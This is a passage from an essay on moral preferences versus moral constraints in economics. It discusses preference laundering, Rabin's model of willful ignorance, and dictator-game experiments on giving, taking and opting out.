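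One remedy is to filter people's preferences before adding them up, which the political theorist Robert Goodin called "laundering" them. Harsanyi wanted to exclude malicious preferences such as sadism and envy, and in some places he seems to exclude kind preferences about other people's lives too. With A's concern removed, the policy helps C. But a filter that removes every preference about other people also removes A's pleasure at B's success, which is part of her own good. A mother is better off when her child recovers from an illness, and a welfare sum should reflect that. The filter has to separate the pleasure from the commitment, which requires finding out why people want what they want.

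### Moral preferences as something to bargain over

A might also protest that the filter treats her moral views as if they didn't matter. The economist Robin Hanson defends the importance of such views in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, a reply to his colleague Tyler Cowen, who had written that justice and beauty matter as well as satisfying people's preferences. Hanson answers that if our moral choices are consistent, they reveal moral preferences, which already include the importance we give to justice and beauty. He adds that nobody wonders why satisfying their *own* moral preferences should matter. Since people often have to act without agreeing about morality, he recommends handling moral disagreements the way economists handle others, by looking for changes that everybody prefers by their own moral standards and for deals in which each side gets more of what it values.

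Hanson doesn't discuss double counting, but in the example his approach can avoid it. Suppose the policy helps C, who keeps 1.5 of the 12 and gives the other 10.5 to B. All three prefer this to helping B directly, because B gets 10.5 instead of 10, C gets 1.5 instead of nothing, and A's concern is worth 5.25 instead of 5. We can see this without adding anybody's preferences together, so it doesn't matter that A's and B's overlap.

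If C can't share, no such deal is available. A and B want one policy and C wants the other, so a vote would favour B by two to one. Voting may be a fair way to settle the disagreement, but the result isn't evidence that helping B does more good. One of Hanson's readers similarly accepted that consistent choices reflect what people think is good, but asked whether people might still be wrong about it, like the millions who went on living in crowded, filthy cities during the plague.

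Hanson's approach is more convincing for making decisions among people who disagree than for measuring how well off they are. Person A can argue and vote for policies that help B as much as she likes. But it would be odd for her to add that the policy should help B because *she* cares about him, and that her caring makes his gain bigger than it looks.

### What each use requires

If Ann's choices are consistent, a combined function can by itself serve the last of Sen's four purposes, which is to describe those choices, and under Hausman's definition it also represents her preferences. For the other three purposes, we have to keep the function's terms separate and know what each contains.

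Ann gives the ticket to Ben while believing that Cath should have it, so to know what she thinks should be done, we need her moral ranking before she weighs it against anything else. If we also want to know whether she approves of the weight she gives to morality, we need something like Sen's ranking of rankings. Her interests and her welfare both come from the self-interest term, but her pleasure at Ben's delight belongs only in her welfare. We can't learn any of this from her choices alone, so we would have to ask her, keeping in mind that people aren't always honest or clear about their motives.

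Much of everyday economics doesn't need this extra work. Sen accepts that commitment plays little part when people buy things for themselves. If a shopper who knows what she likes picks brown bread over white, the same ordering probably reflects her interests, her welfare, her opinion about which loaf to buy and her choice. Sen's exceptions were people who refused to buy South African avocados or to go on holiday in Spain. A shopper who loves avocados but refuses to buy them in protest prefers to go without, even though this doesn't make her lunch any better.

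## Moral preferences or moral limits: what experiments find

The shopper who refuses to buy South African avocados may find a box that doesn't show the country of origin on the front. If her refusal is a preference, like a dislike of the taste, she should want to read the label on the back. But if it is a limit on what she may buy, she might prefer not to look, because she can buy the avocados as long as she doesn't know where they came from.

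Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, built a model on this difference, using a boycott of grapes as his example. One kind of agent subtracts harm to others from her utility, as in a combined function. The other kind pursues only her own interest, subject to a rule against doing anything too likely to cause harm. "People pursue preferences; they seek to circumvent constraints," Rabin wrote. He reissued the paper unrevised in 2019, and a journal version, *Moral constraints and self-serving beliefs*, followed in 2026.

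### Reasons not to look

Suppose an act would benefit the agent by 6 but has a 50% chance of harming someone else by 10. She can find out beforehand, for free, whether it is harmful.

| | Acts without finding out | Finds out first |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the harm equally with her own gain | 6 − 5 = 1 | 3 |
| May not cause an expected harm above 5 | 6 | 3 |

If the first agent finds out, she acts only when the act is harmless. That happens half the time, so she expects 3 instead of 1 and wants to know. The second agent may act in ignorance, because the expected harm is exactly 5, and gets the whole 6. If she finds out, half the time she learns that the harm is certain and has to give up the act, so she would rather not know.

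These two agents also accept different risks, since the first acts whenever the expected harm is at most 6. Rabin removes this difference by matching the limit to the gain, so that both would act at any probability of harm up to 60 percent. Once their beliefs are fixed, we can't tell them apart by watching what they do, but they can still disagree about whether to look. (Raising the gain would also separate them, if the limit stayed where it was. With a gain of 12, the first agent acts even when the harm is certain, while the second still refuses at anything above 60 percent.)

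The second agent doesn't always prefer ignorance. Suppose eight of ten boxes of grapes come from farms that exploit their workers, and neither agent can tell which. The probability of harm is 80 percent, which is too high for either of them. The first agent would like an inspector who marks all eight bad boxes, so that she can buy the other two and harm nobody. The second agent would prefer an inspector who marks only five of the bad boxes. Three of the five unmarked boxes are then bad, which is exactly the 60 percent that her rule allows, so she can buy all five. She judges the probabilities correctly but is biased in her choice of inspector.

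Rabin proves that, whatever information costs, the agent who weighs harm never causes it more often than her matched counterpart with a moral limit. Both value a source of information in the same way, except that the first subtracts the harm she would then cause, so if they choose different sources, hers must lead to less harm. But she may act more often. Suppose the gain is 5, the limit is 5, and the probability of harm is just over half. A full report costs 2, and a free rumour has a one in four chance of bringing the probability just below half. The agent with the limit relies on the rumour and acts a quarter of the time, for an expected 1.25. The agent who weighs harm gains almost nothing from the rumour, because acting at those odds is barely worthwhile for her. She buys the report, acts half the time, and causes no harm, for an expected 0.5 after paying for the report.

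If Rabin is right, telling people something they could easily have looked up may change what they do. Giving them more optional information can make their conduct worse, since they will pick the parts that suit them. Their conduct would improve if they thought about moral principles before they knew where their own interests lay.

Rabin acknowledges that his model has a weak point, because an agent might also hold herself responsible for what she chose not to learn, as negligence law does with companies. He shows that if she does this fully, she behaves much like somebody with ordinary moral preferences. His results therefore depend on people excusing at least some of their chosen ignorance. He also says that the preferences approach is probably adequate most of the time.

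### Dictators who don't click

Economists often study moral motives with the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides money between herself and a stranger who has no say. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published a version that tests whether dictators choose not to learn how their decision affects the stranger. Dictators chose between A, which paid them $6, and B, which paid them $5. In the open version, the stranger got $1 under A and $5 under B, and 14 of 19 dictators gave up a dollar to choose B. In the hidden version, the stranger's amounts were equally likely to be these or the reverse, $5 under A and $1 under B, and dictators could click a button to find out for free. Of 32 dictators, 14 didn't click. For 16 of the 32, the amounts were the same as in the open version, and only 6 of those 16 chose B.

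A simple combined function can't explain this. If *a* is the weight a dictator gives to the stranger's money, she chooses B in the open version when 5 + 5*a* is more than 6 + *a*, which means *a* is above 1/4. In the hidden version, choosing A without clicking is worth 6 + 3*a* on average. Clicking and then picking the option she prefers is worth 5.5 + 5*a* on average, which is higher whenever *a* is above 1/4. So the function predicts that everyone who would choose B in the open version will click in the hidden one.

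Some of the people who didn't click were surely just selfish and had no use for the information. But if all of them had been, the share choosing B would have been the same in both versions, because selfish people would have chosen A in the open version too. With so few dictators, the fall could have been partly luck. *Ignorance by choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations on this experiment. It found that 40 percent of people avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result. If the whole fall came from the people who avoided the information, about two in five of them would have been generous had they known.

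This is the best laboratory evidence for the kind of moral limit Rabin describes, but it applies only to a minority of people. Most did look, as someone with moral preferences would.

### Consistent givers

Other experiments test whether a person's generosity fits any single ranking of outcomes. In 2002 James Andreoni and John Miller reported on 176 people who each made a series of dictator choices, dividing tokens between themselves and a stranger. The price of giving varied, so a token might be worth three times as much to the stranger as to the giver, or a third as much.

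Varying the price of giving can reveal inconsistent choices. Suppose a dictator has 60 tokens, each worth $1 to her or to a stranger. She keeps $40 and gives $20, though she could have chosen $30 each. Later she has 45 tokens, each worth $2 to her or $1 to the stranger, and she chooses $30 each. That takes all 45 tokens, 15 for her and 30 for the stranger. Her earlier choice of $40 for herself and $20 for the stranger would have taken only 40 tokens, leaving 5 unused. No ranking on which more money is better can produce both choices.

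About nine in ten of Andreoni and Miller's participants never contradicted themselves like this, and most of the others did so only slightly. Fewer than a quarter kept everything every time. Many people therefore gave money away in a pattern that a single function could represent, which is what Isaac's "extended utility" requires. We can't tell from this result why they gave. The choices also differed only in price, since the dictator always started with the tokens and could never take anything.

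A good combined function should also connect the choices people make for themselves with those they make for others. According to *Linking Social and Personal Preferences* (2026), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), Alexander Cappelen and colleagues have worked out the conditions under which we can infer how somebody will choose when others are affected from her attitudes to risk and trade-offs in her private choices.

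### When taking is possible

In 2007, the economist John List changed the dictator game by letting some dictators take money. In the ordinary version, the dictator started with $10 and the stranger with $5, and the dictator could give the stranger up to $5. Twenty-nine percent gave nothing. When dictators could also take $1 from the stranger, 65 percent either took the dollar or gave nothing.

In *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, Cox, List and colleagues (2024) explain that this contradicts models that assume convex preferences, as most economic models of generosity do. Convex here means that the further a division is from your favourite, in either direction, the less you like it. If your favourite is to take a dollar and you can't, the next best is to send nothing. So, since 65 percent took money or sent nothing when taking was allowed, 65 percent should have sent nothing when it wasn't,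 but only 29 percent did. Nicholas Bardsley found similar patterns, as did Cappelen with another group of colleagues in Denmark.

The weighted sums of money we used for the prisoner's dilemma make the same prediction, so they fail too. But the results don't rule out every function of the final amounts. A dictator might score taking $1 at 10, giving $2 at 9 and giving nothing at 8. She would take the dollar if allowed and otherwise give $2. This is peculiar, but it doesn't violate Property α, because she gives $2 only when her first choice is unavailable. In an earlier version of their paper, Cox and colleagues noted that the only violation of Property α in List's comparison was at $1.50 and involved two people.

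It seems more likely that these dictators were responding to the options they had. Sending nothing is the meanest thing you can do when you can't take anything, but it looks restrained when you can take a dollar.

Oleg Korenok and his colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2014. Their dictators always chose from the same ways of dividing $20, and only the starting point varied. When the dictator started with all the money, the stranger ended up with $4.05 on average. As more of the money started with the stranger, that average rose to $5.01, $5.61 and $6.59. It was $6.31 when the stranger started with all of it. The differences are statistically significant, except the one between the last two averages.

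In Korenok's experiment, dictators chose from the same final amounts throughout, so any fixed ranking of those amounts implies the same choice every time. Yet they treated giving $5 differently from leaving $5 that already belonged to somebody else. Cox and colleagues therefore count these results, unlike List's, as a violation of Property α. The menu did change for Sen's cake-eater, who had one less piece of cake to choose from.

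We can repair the function by adding a penalty for taking, as we did for breaking promises. Suppose a dictator's utility falls by 0.2 for every dollar she takes from the stranger's starting amount. If she leaves the stranger $5, the penalty is zero if all the money was hers and 3 if it was all the stranger's, so she may leave more in the second case. We need this penalty to explain the dictators' behaviour, but their behaviour doesn't support the idea of moral limits, because most of them took some of the stranger's money, and dictators took more than two-thirds of it on average.

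Two other experiments that Cox and colleagues discuss fit this pattern. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber compared an ordinary dictator game with a "bully" game, in which the money started out divided between the two people and the dictator could give or take. Strangers received an average of $2.46 in the ordinary game and $3.11 in the bully game. When other people rated how socially appropriate each division was, their ratings shifted in the same direction. Robert Oxoby and John Spraggon had people earn the money by answering exam questions. Dictators left more for the stranger when the stranger had earned the money than when the dictators had earned it themselves.

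### Moral reference points

Cox and colleagues propose that people judge a division against a "moral reference point", which has two components. The first is how much each person starts with. The second, which they call the minimal expectations payoff, is the least each person could end up with if the other got as much as possible. For example, if you split $10 and leave the other person $4, you have been fairly generous if you could have left them nothing, but you have kept all you could if the rules guaranteed them $4.

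They replace Property α with a requirement that choices be consistent only between menus with the same reference point. When the reference point moves in somebody's favour, they expect that person to end up with at least as much as before.

They tested this at Georgia State University with 306 dictators and as many recipients. Each pair had $30 between them, and each dictator made two decisions, one of which counted. There were nine versions of the game. In these three, an equal division was always possible:

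| Version | Dictator and recipient start with | The dictator can | Dictator keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | $23 and $7 | Give up to $8 | $20.40 |
| Take | $15 and $15 | Take up to $8 | $19.80 |
| Give or take | $15 and $15 | Give or take up to $8 | $19.10 |

The first two versions offer the same final divisions, and the third adds some that are better for the recipient. By Property α, a dictator who takes $5 when she could have given should also take $5 when she can't give. But across all versions, dictators who faced both kinds of menu kept $0.90 more on average when they could only take. Perhaps taking from somebody feels worse when you had the chance to be generous to them.

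The starting amounts mattered much less. Another group of dictators played one version where they could only give and one where they could only take. They kept $0.12 more when giving, a difference that could easily be chance. This is hard to reconcile with Korenok's results, where only the starting amounts varied. Korenok's recipients gained about $2.26 when $20 moved from the dictator's side to theirs, so moving $8 might be expected to make a difference of about $0.90. Cox and colleagues' theory allows for people who put different weights on its two components, but it doesn't explain why one experiment found a clear effect of starting amounts and the other almost none.

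The small effects are another reason for caution. In the three versions where dictators could keep at most $19, the overall difference was only $0.23 and not statistically significant. Cox and colleagues also tested only for effects in the predicted direction. They first circulated the paper in 2016, and the listing for that version gives February 2025 as its latest revision.

A separate comparison found a larger effect. Two groups of dictators started with $19 each, while their recipients had $11. In one group the recipient could end up with as little as $3, and in the other the recipient was guaranteed at least $11. After adjusting for the different options available, dictators kept about $2.20 less when the recipient's minimum was higher. So the higher minimum seems to have raised the amount dictators thought they had to leave.

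Cox and colleagues also found the pattern in games where the other person can respond. In the investment game, both players start with $10, and the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends to the second. The moonlighting game is similar, but the first player may also take up to half of the second player's money. First players who took nothing in the moonlighting game sent $4 on average, compared with $5.97 for first players in the investment game. This comparison is less clean than the one between dictators, because the moonlighting average excludes people who took money, while the investment average still includes people who would have taken money if they could.

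One version of the theory is a combined function in which the weight on the recipient's money depends on the reference amounts. Suppose the dictator maximizes the logarithm of her own final amount plus *w* times the logarithm of the recipient's, where *w* is the recipient's reference amount divided by 1.5 times the dictator's. If the two components count equally, the reference point in the "take" version is $15 for the dictator and $11 for the recipient, so *w* is 11/(1.5 × 15), or 0.49, and she keeps about $20. In the "give or take" version, both reference amounts are $11, so *w* rises to 0.67 and she keeps $18.

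This function still adds self-interest to moral value, but the weight it uses depends on what else she could have done. That supports Chang's doubt that one weight applies to every choice. It also means a weight measured in one experiment may not predict the same person's behaviour in the next.

### Paying to stay out

In 2012 Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber let people opt out of the dictator game. They could take $10 and leave a stranger with nothing, or enter the game and decide how to divide a larger sum with the stranger. Many took the $10 even when they could have entered and kept $11, or kept the same $10 and given the stranger $1.

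No function that depends only on the final amounts of money, with more money always better, can represent this choice. Rabin's idea fits it well. If entering the game creates a duty to share, somebody who wants to keep her money can avoid the duty by staying out, much as the shopper can avoid reading the label. Ellingsen and Mohlin draw the same contrast with charity. An altruist welcomes a chance to give, while a merely decent person may give when a fundraiser asks but try hard to avoid meeting one.

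But Ellingsen and Mohlin (2026), in *A Model of Social Duties*, put duties inside the utility function. They distinguish strict duties (what you must do) from liberal duties (what you ought to do). Violating either kind lowers your utility by an amount that depends on how strict the duty is and rises in proportion to the harm done to others. People differ in how dutiful they are, which Ellingsen describes as how they trade blame off against material gain. Dutifulness is therefore a weight, like our *w*, and a large enough material gain can outweigh even a strict duty.

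Their approach can explain why somebody stays out of the game. Suppose anybody who enters has a duty to share equally, and feels blame worth $0.30 for every dollar by which the stranger falls short of half. If she enters a game with $11 and keeps it all, the stranger is $5.50 short. Her utility is 11 − 1.65 = 9.35, less than the 10 she gets by staying out. With $12, it is 12 − 1.80 = 10.20, so she enters. If the duty were absolute, a selfish person would stay out until the game offered more than $20, since she would keep only half. The sum at which people start to enter could therefore help to show whether they weigh the duty against their own gain or treat it as absolute.

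Ellingsen and Mohlin's earlier *A Theory of Decency* (2019) claims that this kind of function can also account for willful ignorance. The 2026 model has some independent support because it was not only estimated from choices but also tested against other people's ratings of how appropriate various acts were. Without such ratings, we could explain each new result by inventing a duty to fit it.

### Choices that might not count

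Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger looked for moral motives that don't depend on consequences. They asked people to make a decision that would take effect only with a certain probability. If it didn't take effect, the same thing would happen whatever the person had chosen.

Someone who cares only about consequences should make the same choice however likely it is to count, because her choice makes no difference when it doesn't count. Now suppose a selfish choice would gain her 5 if it took effect, and making the dutiful choice is worth 3 to her even if it has no effect. She chooses selfishly when her choice is certain to count, but does her duty when it has only an even chance of counting, because the selfish choice is then worth 2.5 on average.

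Chen and Schonger reported that people's choices changed with the probability, and inferred that some of them cared about the decision itself. This is evidence against functions whose only moral term is other people's welfare. It doesn't support moral limits either, because someone with an absolute duty would fulfil it at every probability. Someone who cared only about consequences would also never change her choice. Only a person who trades duty against consequences switches, so the result favours a combined function with a term for the act.

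There are less flattering explanations for generous choices that probably won't count. Such choices let people think well of themselves while risking little, and people may also think less carefully about decisions that are unlikely to matter.

In work published in 2024, Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger estimated how large the moral terms are. They had people play prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a division and the other can refuse it. They then fitted a function containing the player's own money, a concern about the other player's money and the Kantian "what if everybody did it?" term of homo moralis. People differed a good deal, but two types described most of them fairly well. One type combined the Kantian term with a dislike of inequality, and the other combined it with spite. Apparently a person can care about doing what would be best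 if everybody did it and still dislike seeing the other player do well.

These estimates suggest that a useful combined function needs at least two moral terms. They can't show that people weigh morality rather than treat it as a limit, because van Leeuwen and Alger assumed a weighted function to make the estimates. Rabin gives a reason why all such estimates may also overstate how strong morality is outside the laboratory. Laboratory games usually make it obvious who gains and who loses, but in ordinary life it is often unclear what fairness requires, and people may use that uncertainty as an excuse.

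### Self-image, and what a richer function can't easily fit

Economists usually fit chosen ignorance into a utility function by adding a term for what people think of themselves. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews a large economic literature that treats a person's identity as her beliefs about her own character.

We can apply this to the act that gains the agent 6 and has an even chance of harming somebody. Suppose doing it in ignorance makes her think slightly worse of herself, which subtracts 1 from her utility, and knowingly doing harm subtracts 8. If she doesn't find out whether the act is harmful, she does it and gets 5. If she is going to find out, she expects only 3, because she will act only if it is harmless. So she avoids the information, and if somebody forces it on her, she behaves better. An agent with Rabin's limit would do the same.

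This works because the function now depends on what the agent believed when she acted, as well as on what happens to the two people. Rabin writes his own limit this way, as a utility function that subtracts more than the act could be worth whenever the agent thinks harm is too likely. When beliefs count among the outcomes, a limit and a large penalty can produce the same choices. *A model of moral balancing under motivated reasoning* (Flörchinger, 2026) describes self-image itself as a constraint on selfishness.

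The two accounts still disagree about large gains. An agent who loses 8 in self-image from knowingly causing harm will do it for a gain of 9, while one with a strict limit won't. Experiments with a few dollars at stake can provide little evidence about this disagreement, and as we saw with absolute duties, a large enough penalty can produce the same choices as a strict limit over any fixed range of gains.

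The two views may also lead to different advice. In Rabin's account, a bystander can improve people's conduct by making them face the facts. Vu suggests moralizing can backfire, because it threatens people's self-image and gives them more reason to avoid the facts. She recommends making the ethical option the default instead, but says the effect of moral emphasis needs more systematic testing.

*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) reports the result that seems hardest to explain with a richer utility function. In its experiments, which had over 9,000 participants, some people had to recommend a product to somebody else and could earn a commission on one of the products. They could say whether they wanted to learn about the commission before or after they saw the evidence about quality. Learning about it first makes it easier to persuade yourself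 that the product with the commission is better. More than 40 percent preferred conditions that made it easier to distort their beliefs, even at a cost to themselves, and 30 percent preferred conditions that made it harder.

An adviser has the same information by the time she makes her recommendation, whichever order she receives it in. If she interprets it correctly, she will hold the same beliefs about the products, and no term for money, honesty or the customer's welfare in her utility function gives her a reason to care about the order. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia used a random procedure to decide whether people got the order they had asked for, and people who had made the same request behaved differently depending on whether they got it. Feeling virtuous about asking to see the evidence first doesn't explain this difference, because people who made that request could feel equally virtuous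 whichever order they got.

We could count the order as part of the outcome, but then we would be fitting the utility function to choices we had already seen. The more natural explanation is that the order changed what people believed. A utility function takes beliefs as given and represents how much the agent wants each outcome, so adding moral terms to it can't explain why her beliefs shift to suit her interests. Rabin's formal model doesn't explain this either, because his agents choose their evidence selectively but interpret it correctly.

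The 30 percent are harder for both accounts to explain. An agent with Rabin's limit should want as much room for excuses as she can get. An agent with moral preferences and sound judgement would not need to protect herself from the commission. These people seem to expect to judge badly once they know what they stand to gain, and many of them want to prevent it.
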